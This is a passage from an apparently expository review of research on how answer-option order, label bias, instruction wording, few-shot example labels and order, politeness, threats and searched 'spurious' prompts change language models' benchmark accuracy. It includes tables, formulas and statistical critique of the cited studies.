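Both biases matter most when the model is uncertain, because a small bias can't reverse a large lead. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 open models and found that the order mainly changed answers to questions where the two most likely answer letters had similar probabilities.

The simplest experiment permutes the option texts and leaves the letters in place. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) did this with InstructGPT and GPT-4 on five tests in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. *Order Matters*, their Megagon Labs summary of the work, reports gaps of up to 75 points between the best and worst orders. On one test where GPT-4 scored above 90%, its gap was 13.1 points. These are worst cases, because the researchers picked the best and worst orders separately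 for each question, knowing the answers. GPT-4's gap is therefore roughly the share of questions it got right in some orders and wrong in others.

Permuting the texts shows the combined effect of $b$ and $c$. Separating them requires breaking the link between letter and position, which Zheng and colleagues did in two ways. In one test they shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C. In the other they removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text. The table shows results for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. "Imbalance" is the standard deviation, in points, of four accuracies, one for each correct answer letter, and would be close to zero for an unbiased model.

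| Version of the prompt | Imbalance | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Letters A to D in order | 5.5 | 67.2 |
| Digits 1 to 4 | 3.8 | 65.8 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7 |
| Model told that the options are shuffled | 6.1 | 66.3 |
| Model told to think step by step | 4.5 | 66.8 |

The imbalance persisted when letters were no longer tied to positions but mostly disappeared when the letters were removed, so this model's bias was mainly label bias. Without labels, however, Llama-30B still had a pronounced bias, and the bias of two Llama-2 models grew slightly on two of the three tests, perhaps because their label and position biases had been cancelling each other out. The comparison is imperfect because removing the letters also changed the scoring rule, making the open models' answers depend on the probability of a whole option text. *Look at the Text* (2024) objects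 to scoring only the first token of a reply, and Hua and colleagues later raised much the same objection.

The position of the correct answers could change a model's score substantially. Llama-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the correct answers in their original positions, 68.2% when every correct answer was A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was D. With every correct answer at A, it beat GPT-3.5, which was normally 14 points ahead.

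Brucks and Toubia, of Columbia Business School, separated the two biases with a fuller design. They showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as three lists of five countries, and asked whether the second or the third set was closer to the first. They drew the sets at random, so the model should choose each answer about equally often overall. For each of 180 triplets of sets, they tested every combination of five two-way choices: whether the labels were letters or unusual symbols, the order of the labels, the order of the sets, whether the question said "closer" or "farther", and whether the model had to explain its answer. This gives $2^5 = 32$ prompts per triplet.

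GPT-4 chose the first of the two sets in 63% of cases overall, and the label B over C in 74%. When symbols replaced the letters, a preference for the first option largely replaced the label bias. The model chose "%" over "*" in only 54% of cases, but it chose the first option in 73%, up from 54% with letters. Asking for an explanation weakened the preference for the first option in GPT-4 and strengthened it in GPT-3. GPT-4 was most biased when the letters were in order and the prompt used the word "closer", choosing B 92% of the time. Llama 3.1 was most biased with symbols, choosing the first option 99% of the time.

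The study's figures are less uniform than the school's press release suggests. When the options were labelled with letters, GPT-4 chose the first one only slightly more often than chance, but the release, *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), states that such tools overwhelmingly favour the first option however the prompt is written.

### Telling the model, and averaging over orders

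Telling the model that the order means nothing didn't help in two studies. Brucks and Toubia tried it in a second experiment with 64,800 prompts about single words. GPT-4 chose the first option 63.8% of the time when the prompt stated that they had randomised the order and labels, and 65.0% when it stated that they had chosen them deliberately. The statements had a larger effect on Llama 3.1, but it favoured the second option after either one. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a similar instruction, which didn't help either, as the table shows.

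Averaging over prompts worked much better. For each triplet in the first experiment, Brucks and Toubia took the majority answer across all 32 prompts. Single prompts had led the models to pick the same arbitrary set up to 100% of the time, but the majority answer was that set 50.01% of the time for GPT-4 and 50.06% for Llama 3.1. The design guarantees much of this balance, because a model that always chose the first option would also produce an even split. Brucks and Toubia note that a coin flip would be unbiased too, so they checked the answers on single words against a rough independent measure of similarity. Averaging had also made the answers more accurate.

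How to average also matters. Suppose a model compares two options, X and Y. The log-odds of choosing X are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing X. Suppose that the model's preference for X contributes 0.5 to the log-odds, and that position adds 1.0 when X comes first and subtracts 1.0 when X comes second:

$$\text{X first: } 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5,\quad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.5}} \approx 82\%$$

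$$\text{X second: } 0.5 - 1.0 = -0.5,\quad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.5}} \approx 38\%$$

A researcher who used only one order would report either a strong preference for X or a moderate preference for Y. Averaging the two log-odds gives $(1.5 - 0.5)/2 = 0.5$, which is exactly the model's preference and corresponds to a 62% chance of choosing X. Averaging the two percentages gives about 60%, and the gap grows with the position effect. With a position effect of 3.0, the model chooses X 97% of the time in one order and 8% in the other. The percentages then average 52%, while the averaged log-odds still give 62%. At temperature 0, the model's choices no longer show the preference, because it picks X whenever X comes first and Y whenever Y comes first.

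Averaging percentages therefore gets the direction of the preference right but understates its strength. It is still the right way to measure how often the model would pick X from shuffled lists. It is also easier when a provider returns only text, because log-odds estimated from repeated runs are infinite if the model gives the same answer every time.

The same two numbers also reveal the bias. The log-odds of choosing whichever option comes first are 1.5 when that option is X and 0.5 when it is Y, and their average is the position effect of 1.0. Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, extends this to any number of options. It assumes that the observed probability of a letter $d$ is proportional to a prior for the letter times a term for the content $o$ beside it:

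$$P_{\text{observed}}(d) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(d)\, P_{\text{content}}(o)$$

The researcher rotates the options so that every text appears once beside every letter, then averages the logarithms of the observed probabilities for each letter. The content terms add up to the same total for every letter, so the remaining differences between letters come from the prior. In the study, rotating about 5% of the questions was enough for a stable estimate. The researcher can then divide the estimated prior out of the answers to the remaining questions, using only one option order per question and no answer key. The prior combines label and position bias, and the correction works without separating them.

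The method needs the model's probabilities, but some commercial models return only text. Zheng and colleagues approximated GPT-3.5's probabilities by sampling 100 answers, though sampling that many removes much of the saving in computation. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, calls permuting the options the only workable remedy for text-only models, which is slightly too strong given that sampling is possible.

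### How often answers change, and where they land

A bias score can hide which problem a correction has solved. Ok and colleagues show this by asking each question once per rotation of its $K$ options. If the model sticks with the same text, its answers fall once on each letter. Only questions whose answer changes can make some letters more common than others. With $F$ for the share of such questions (the flip rate) and $g(r)$ for the share of their answers that fall on letter $r$, the share of all answers on that letter is

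$$f(r) = (1-F)\frac{1}{K} + F\,g(r).$$

The standard deviation of $f$ across letters, a common measure of bias, is therefore exactly $F$ times the standard deviation of $g$. Suppose reordering the options changes one model's answer on 40% of four-option questions, and 43.75% of its answers to those questions are A. Reordering changes a second model's answer on only 10% of questions, but the model always chooses the letter A on those. If the other letters share the rest equally, both models answer A 32.5% of the time and every other letter 22.5% of the time. They get the same bias score, although the order affects four times as many questions for the first model.

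Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with a method in which the model answers each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse. The method multiplies the two probabilities for each option and picks the option with the highest product. The table gives averages for the open models they tested, on tests with at least three options. The accuracy range is the difference between a model's accuracy when the correct answer has the most favorable letter and when it has the least favorable. A reversal is a pair of models that swap places in the ranking when the option order changes.

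| Correction | Accuracy range (points) | Pairs of models with a reversal | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in questions always answered wrongly (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 15.4% | 0 | 0 |
| PriDe | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and its reverse | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| Both | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe spread the changed answers more evenly across the letters but, on average, barely changed their number. Asking in both directions removed about a third of the changed answers and stabilised the rankings. For many questions, though, the stable answer was wrong, so correctness improved less than stability.

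Shuffling also protects against an answer key that uses some positions more than others. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had models write multiple-choice questions. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. A model that tends to choose B would score too well on a test where B is correct unusually often. When the options had no labels, the correct answers shifted towards first place, much as GPT-4's choices did with unusual symbols. In this study, simply telling the models to balance the positions of the correct answers did help, especially with reasoning models.

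Shuffling cannot fix options that give the answer away. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on legal exam questions by showing them only the answer options. Moving the correct answer through all four positions changed the models' average scores by at most 0.022 compared with the printed order.

### Larger models and written reasoning

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test of order effects, covering models from 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. The researchers ran all of MMLU, about 14,000 questions, four times per configuration. The correct answer was A for every question in the first run, B in the second, C in the third and D in the fourth. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the results combine label and position bias. The models either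 answered directly or reasoned first, and the prompts contained either no solved examples or five. All the models ran with their thinking modes off. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions.

| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
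| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scale and written reasoning both reduce the bias. The evidence for reasoning is good. In prompts without examples, reasoning narrowed the gap for six of the eight models, often by more than half. The evidence for scale depends heavily on the smallest model. Averaged over the four columns, the gap is 20.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.4 for Qwen3-8B and 4.4 for GPT-5.2, so almost all of the improvement is between the first two. When the models answered directly without examples, Qwen3-235B had nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B.

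Results for individual models and settings are even harder to predict. Five plain examples raised DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points but lowered GPT-5.2's from 3.6 to 2.2. When the models reasoned, the examples instead lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's gap from 3.4 to 1.0 and raised GPT-5.2's from 3.6 to 8.1, the largest in that column. Chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain this, since random changes would mostly cancel out over 14,000 questions. Li and colleagues suggest that examples can add their own bias if their correct answers are spread unevenly across the letters. The order of the examples could also matter, but neither explains why the same examples affected two large models in opposite ways.

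The results in other languages are no easier to predict. The models answered 1,425 questions in each language other than English, with no examples in the prompt, and reasoned before answering. With samples of that size, a gap of a point or two is weak evidence of a real difference.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
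| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese was 20.8 points, slightly larger than that of the 1.7B model. Qwen3-32B was stable in four languages but had a gap of almost 30 points in Arabic. Testing either model only in English would not have revealed these gaps.

### Are thinking models immune?

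Li and colleagues also report that thinking models are "nearly immune to position bias". On multiple-choice questions, they tested two models with thinking switched on, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, both from the same company. DeepSeek-V4 was already close to uniform across option positions when it reasoned without its thinking mode, so the evidence for an improvement comes mainly from DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy also fell slightly with thinking on.

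Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on law school admission questions and found that shuffling the options had no meaningful effect on performance. Comparing accuracy before and after a shuffle is a weaker test than putting every correct answer at one letter, because a model that favours C gains on some questions and loses on others, so the changes can cancel out. Five of the eight models also scored at least 97% on the larger question set, so few of their answers were uncertain enough for a shuffle to change them.

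Few studies of option order measure how often a model's answers change when the same prompt is run twice. Ok and colleagues did so for three recent OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions, and compared that rate with how often answers changed when the options were reordered. Reordering changed 1.6% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, and rerunning the same prompt changed 1.7%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 6.7% and 6.2%. Neither model showed a detectable effect of order beyond ordinary variation between runs. GPT-6 Luna showed a small but real effect, with 21.0% of answers changing after reordering and 16.8% after rerunning.

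Harder judgments give a very different result. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave frontier reasoning models two versions of a machine learning experiment, one with a deliberate methodological flaw, and asked which was sounder. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons but in both orders for only 43% of the pairs, so for about 46% of the pairs it was right in one order and wrong in the other. The newer Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of the pairs.

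Chance accounts for part of this, because each comparison ran only once. But models that were right in only one order were often right when the sound version came first, which points to a real preference for the first position. A judge model found that in 92% of such cases, Opus 4.6's explanation had correctly identified the flaw. The model could evidently spot the flaw but still chose the flawed version when it came first. The test probably overstates how common the problem is, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that some models had solved in both orders.

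Order may matter mainly when the model is unsure, which would explain these results. Reasoning can remove the bias from a knowledge question by making the correct answer clear, but it helps less when there is no correct answer. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the choices of four small language models, with position bias as one parameter. Written reasoning raised that parameter from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 for Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3 8B, it reversed the bias, from 0.31 to −1.14. Questions about values and personality also lack a correct answer. In *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), Schwager, Hau and colleagues found that changing the option symbols in personality questionnaires moved most small models' answers further than rewording the items did.

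### Very long lists

Some tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis code or a software tool, offer far more than four options. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with lists of 5 to 160 options, and some with up to 640. Accuracy fell steadily as the lists grew. Reasoning before answering raised accuracy but did not stop the decline.

Longer prompts explain only part of this. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to short lists raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by an average of 1.1 points on a search task and lowered it by an average of 6.5 points on a medical one. As the lists themselves got longer, the model's score for the correct option fell while the scores for the wrong options stayed about the same, until in some cases a wrong option scored highest. The model also increasingly chose options near the start of the list, so it found the correct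 answer less often the later it appeared. It still favored the start when Lin and colleagues reversed the numbering, which suggests position bias rather than a preference for low numbers.

Two remedies each raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by roughly 20 points on both tasks when there were 160 options. One splits the list into small groups, has the model pick an option from each, and then has it choose among those picks. The other shuffles the options several times and combines the model's answers. Both require running the model several times per question.

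## Wording, instructions and worked examples

The layout of a prompt and the order of its options carry no information about the task, so ideally they would have no effect. Instructions and worked examples do describe the task, yet in experiments from 2021 and 2022, models often did about as well with an irrelevant instruction, or with randomly labelled examples, as with correct ones. Reordering the examples, however, could lower a model's accuracy to the level of guessing. Later work found many conditions in which wrong content does affect performance, but the effects of wording remained hard to predict.

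### Instructions for the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, used a task called natural language inference. The model reads two texts and decides whether the second follows from the first. They wrote more than 30 templates to go around the two texts:

| Kind of template | Example of the added text |
|---|---|
| Correct instruction | "Are we justified in saying that" |
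| Related but wrong task | "Can that be paraphrased as" |
| Unrelated task | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant sentence | A remark about boiling bonito flakes |
| Empty | None |

The models ranged from 235 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Webson and Pavlick trained most of them on up to 256 solved examples in each template, and gave GPT-3 its examples in the prompt. With these examples, the irrelevant sentences worked as well as the correct instructions for every model, while the empty templates did far worse.

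Solved examples reveal the task even if the instruction doesn't, so this is less strange than it sounds. The results without examples are harder to explain. T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on many tasks with written instructions, was right 78% of the time when the question in the template was whether the second text was grammatically correct. It did no better with the correct instruction in the table. All the texts were grammatical, so a model that really judged grammar would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. On average, though, T0++ did better with correct instructions than with any other kind of template.

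The answer words mattered more than the instructions. For one small model trained on 32 examples, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22 points. Another model learned faster from a misleading question with the answers "yes" and "no" than from a proper question with the answers "cat" and "dog".

Webson and Pavlick concluded that models don't use instructions as people do, but they had only assumed how people would respond. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption with online workers, each of whom saw only one test item. When a complaint about Middle English grammar replaced the instruction, people still judged whether the second of two texts followed from the first, and 79% of their answers were right. The four models scored between 67% and 83%. A model's success despite an irrelevant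 instruction is therefore not evidence that it uses instructions differently from people.

People and models did differ in how they responded to misleading instructions. For these instructions, the researchers chose texts for which the stated task and the inference task had opposite answers, so each reply showed which task the person or model had done. People mostly did what the instruction said, while T0++ and a similar model, Flan-T5, tended to do the inference task anyway. GPT-4 behaved more like people, but unevenly. When asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it gave the answer to the inference task every time. The researchers tested each misleading instruction on only five pairs of texts, so the results for individual instructions are rough.

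### Examples with wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether few-shot examples need correct labels. They put 16 solved examples in each prompt and replaced the correct labels with ones drawn at random from the same set of possible labels. They tested six models, each with two ways of computing the answer, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered scores by no more than about five points, and on average by 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

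Other parts of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered most models' scores by a further 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered the scores of models that predicted the label directly by 5 to 16 points. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what the inputs looked like and which answers were possible.

Two features of the design make the result less surprising. With two possible labels, a random label is right half the time, so the examples don't consistently support a wrong rule. Some of the models also barely beat guessing on many datasets, so they had little accuracy to lose. Min and colleagues addressed the first point by making every label wrong. In most of these tests, two models still kept at least 92% of the benefit of having examples, but one of them, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points in classification.

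Later studies flipped the labels systematically, for example by marking every positive review as negative. A model that ignores the labels keeps its usual accuracy, while one that learns the flipped rule becomes less accurate than random guessing. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), the largest models fell below guessing and the small ones did not. GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipped labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse if they beat guessing with correct labels.

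Training matters as well as size. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) found that models trained to follow instructions could not follow flipped labels on any of its datasets. Further training on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels partly restored the ability. A researcher who redefines a label through examples, such as by using "negative" in an unusual technical sense, therefore can't assume that a model will adopt the new meaning. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which even hundreds of examples did not reliably override a label's ordinary meaning in smaller models.

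The mix of labels in the examples can matter even more than whether the labels are correct. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) tested six models with eight examples per prompt. When all eight had the same label, accuracy on new items was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were shuffled. One model, Qwen3-8B, got 42% right when seven of the eight examples shared a label, but 0% when all eight did. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) found that when a prompt had only one example, its label influenced how often Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 gave each answer. On one inference dataset, both models matched the true mix of answers best when the prompt had no examples.

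The choice of examples also matters. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) studied commercial models that read a text and return a probability for each option in a list. For every new text, software searched a pool of labelled texts for the most similar ones and put them in the prompt. When Bodner gave 30% of the pool wrong but plausible labels, the main model, Jev, scored 7.0 points lower, and six other models scored an average of 12.6 points lower. Four of the six did worse than with no examples. Jev's score fell roughly 13 points further when the wrong labels all named the same option than when they were spread over several.

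These losses are larger than those in Min and colleagues' study, probably because the examples closely resembled the text to be labelled. A wrong label on a nearly identical complaint is much stronger evidence for a wrong answer than one on an unrelated complaint. Correctly labelled examples raised Jev's accuracy on new items by 7.7 points but lowered that of another model, Decider Flash, by 14.5.

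Bodner's results for option descriptions are more intuitive. A one-line description of each option raised Jev's accuracy by 25 points when the options had invented names, but added almost nothing when the names were already clear.

### The order of the examples

There are 40,320 ways to order eight examples, and researchers usually pick one without much thought. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* that, with the same examples, some orders brought GPT-3 and similar models close to the best published accuracy, while others left their accuracy near chance. The problem affected models of every size they tested, and an order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another.

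A newer study compares the effect of the order with that of choosing different examples. Warren Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters: Rethinking Prompt Construction in In-Context Learning*, built ten sets of examples per task and tried each in ten orders. With $a_{ij}$ for the accuracy of set $i$ in order $j$, they computed

$$\text{order effect} = \operatorname{mean}_i\big(\operatorname{std}_j\, a_{ij}\big), \qquad \text{choice effect} = \operatorname{mean}_j\big(\operatorname{std}_i\, a_{ij}\big).$$

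Averaged over 15 models and a range of tasks, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.97 points when the order of the examples varied and 2.25 when the choice of examples varied. Order mattered slightly more than choice for GPT-5 Nano (2.3 against 2.0) and less for Gemma-3-27B (1.6 against 2.6). Lu and colleagues reported much larger drops, but those were extreme cases. If accuracies followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the best and worst of 128 orders would be about ten points apart.

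An order that does well on one set of items tends to do well on other items from the same task. Warren Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on 1,000 labelled items and picked the best. On a separate set of items, that order did nearly as well as the best of the 128 and clearly better than the average. About 250 labelled items were enough to find a good order. But the best order for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, was about average on MATH, a harder mathematics test, and the best order for MATH was about average on GSM8K.

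Adding more examples to a prompt can make accuracy more sensitive to their order, depending on the task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) shuffled the same examples five times and measured how much accuracy varied. The variation stayed low in classification but grew with the number of examples in reasoning tasks, where each example included a worked solution. This happened with both a thinking model and an ordinary one.

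Researchers may be able to leave worked solutions out of prompts for strong models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that worked solutions no longer improved the reasoning of recent strong models and mainly showed them how to format the answer. Some of the apparent benefit had come from a fault in widely used testing software, which scored models too low on GSM8K when the prompt contained no examples.

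### Politeness, tips and threats

Much popular advice about prompts concerns tone. Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes models as "being cajoled, not programmed" and as sensitive to details with no obvious reason to matter.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) tested such advice with far more repetition than usual. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, they gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and ran each question 100 times per prompt at temperature 0. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". The table shows the percentage of questions each model passed with the command minus the percentage it passed with "please". The pass mark is the number of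 correct runs, out of 100, needed to pass a question.

| Pass mark | GPT-4o (points) | GPT-4o-mini (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 runs | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| At least 90 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| At least 51 | 4.0 | −6.6 |

Only the last figure for GPT-4o-mini was statistically significant, but the differences on single questions were very large. With "please", GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 percentage points higher on one question and 63 points lower on another.

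Simple sampling error can't explain gaps this large. With 100 independent runs per prompt, chance would produce a largest gap of about 20 points among 198 questions. But runs at temperature 0 may not be independent, since requests the provider processes in the same batch may share errors. Temperature 0 can also turn a tiny change in a near-tie between answers into a different reply in most runs, so a 60-point swing doesn't mean that politeness greatly changed the model's ability to answer the question.

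The same experiment seemed to show that formatting instructions matter more than tone. Removing the line that specified the form of the answer lowered the share of questions answered correctly in all 100 runs by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini. The share answered correctly in at least 51% of runs did not change significantly, so the line mainly made correct answers more consistent. But the polite and commanding prompts did about as badly as the prompt without the line, even though Wharton's summary of the report shows the line in both. Either changing the opening words lowered scores as much as removing the line, or these two prompts lacked it too.

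In a later report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), the same group tested tips and threats on five models, including the reasoning model o4-mini. The prompts included offers of a thousand or a trillion dollars and threats to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. The models answered the GPQA questions and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, this time with 25 runs per question at temperature 1.

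Most effects on average accuracy were small, with two exceptions. One prompt, written as an email, warned the model that it would be shut down if it failed. This sharply lowered the scores of two Gemini models, which replied to the email instead of answering the question. Another prompt told the model that it desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the engineering questions by almost 10 points, but no other model had a comparable gain.

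Accuracy on single questions again changed in both directions, by up to 36 points, and Meincke and colleagues concluded that there is no reliable way to predict which questions a prompt will help. The evidence is weaker than in their first report because gaps this large can arise by chance. If a model answers a question correctly about half the time, two sets of 25 runs will differ by 36 points or more once or twice in a hundred comparisons. A test with 198 questions and eight prompts could therefore produce several such gaps by chance, and nobody could predict where they would occur.

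Bodner's results suggest how useless prompting tricks come to seem effective. Personas, polite phrases and capital letters changed Jev's accuracy by less than two points. Yet 12 of 53 edits that added no content passed a simple screening test that set no minimum effect size. Someone who tried many phrases and kept the ones that seemed to help would have a list of tips, most of which would do nothing on new questions.

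### Expert advice on forecasting

Advice about how to reason seems more promising than flattery, especially when it comes from research on people who are good at the task. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 such additions to a plain prompt. Four models estimated the probability of 100 events, such as a bankruptcy or a rise in interest rates, whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended. The researchers scored the forecasts with the Brier score, where $p_i$ is the forecast and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

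$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, so they did only slightly better.

In the main analysis, none of the 37 additions significantly improved on the plain prompt. The best one, which asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur, lowered the score by 0.014 (lower is better). In a simpler analysis, this prompt and two others did improve the score significantly, one of which told the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events.

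Two prompts clearly made the forecasts worse. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for updating a probability in light of new evidence, raised the score by 0.030. Asking them to propose several forecasts, evaluate these and select one raised it by 0.033. Each increase is almost as large as the models' entire advantage over always forecasting 50%.

Overconfidence may be part of the reason. Forecasts were on average 20 points away from 50% with the Bayesian prompt, compared with 13 with the plain prompt. The scoring rule penalizes unjustified confidence. If an event has a 60% chance, forecasting 80% instead of 60% worsens the expected score from 0.24 to 0.28. But confidence alone can't explain the Bayesian prompt's worse scores, because chain-of-thought prompts also moved forecasts further from 50% and scored slightly better than the plain prompt.

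Schoenegger and colleagues then combined the most promising additions and tested 18 longer prompts on six models, including the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. In the first study, telling models to start from historical frequencies and telling them to think step by step had each lowered the score by 0.011. If these gains had been real and independent, a prompt with both instructions would have lowered it by about 0.022, but the combined prompt made no difference. Either the first gains were partly luck, or the effects of the two instructions don't add together, or the instructions don't help the new models.

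Only one prompt in the second study had a significant effect, and it made forecasts less accurate, raising the Brier score by 0.023. It was written by a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. The prompt told the model to state its odds, think of two or three related statements, revise the odds on the assumption that each was true, and settle on a final estimate. The average forecast with this prompt rose to 50%, while the six models' overall averages were between 41.5% and 44.8%. Perhaps imagining related developments led the models to give the events higher odds.

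The study used 100 questions, many of them about whether some figure would rise within a week, and better reasoning can do little to improve forecasts on such questions. The results therefore don't show that good forecasting advice is useless to models in general.

### Searching for unrelated prompts that work

If good advice can lower accuracy, irrelevant text might raise it. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for prompts that improve a model's answers without mentioning the task. They worked as follows:

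1. A generator model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes 24 prompts about such things as lighthouse keepers, sealed archives or silent bells. Software rejects any that contain forbidden words, such as "equation" or "calculate" for mathematics.
2. The target model answers a batch of training questions with each prompt, and the five prompts with the highest accuracy survive.
3. The generator writes 24 variations on the survivors, and the target model tries these on new questions mixed with some old ones. This happens three times.
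4. The best prompts overall compete on a validation set, and the winner goes on to the test questions.

The search thus tries about 96 prompts for each combination of model and benchmark. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and story-based reasoning. The program PromptWizard optimises ordinary, relevant prompts for each benchmark.

| Model | Searched unrelated prompts | "Think step by step" | PromptWizard |
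|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | 35.9% | 34.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.8% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2% | 59.8% | 68.0% |

The unrelated prompts beat "think step by step" by more than 13 points for Qwen3.5-27B but did not beat it for the smallest model.

The winning prompts probably have some relation to the task. Batorski and colleagues showed that the prompts' wording was about as far from a description of the task as random text is, but that comparison can miss metaphors. One prompt for GPQA describes four figures marked A to D, three with broken shadows and one with a solid shadow, and tells the model to mark the letter of the solid one. This fairly describes a multiple-choice question with one correct answer. The generator was also instructed to encourage a disciplined style of answering, and every prompt had to specify the form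 of the final answer.

The search may also have selected for short replies. The software cut off every reply after 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and a model that reasons step by step can easily reach that limit before it gives an answer. The scores fit this explanation. Qwen3.5-27B solved only 54% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K with one of the standard reasoning prompts, but 92% with the searched prompt. The lower score was not much better than the 40% of a model with a thirtieth of its parameters. On OpenBookQA, a set of easy science questions that need little reasoning, "think step by step" and the searched prompts all scored about 96%.

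The researchers also searched for one prompt per model that would work on all seven benchmarks. The best one for Qwen3.5-27B describes a filter that "removes all conversational elements, context, and justification" and leaves only the answer. It averaged 73.3%, the same as using a separate prompt for each benchmark. This prompt tells the model to be brief, which would help greatly if long replies were being cut off. The study gives no figures on how many replies hit the length limit, so this explanation is a guess. Repeating the comparison with a higher limit would test it.

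The researchers also had the generator write prompts made up mostly of meaningless strings, with just enough English to ask for a direct answer in the right form. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55% with these prompts and 54% with the readable ones. The stories about shadows and tiles may therefore have added nothing to the effect of the few words about how to answer.

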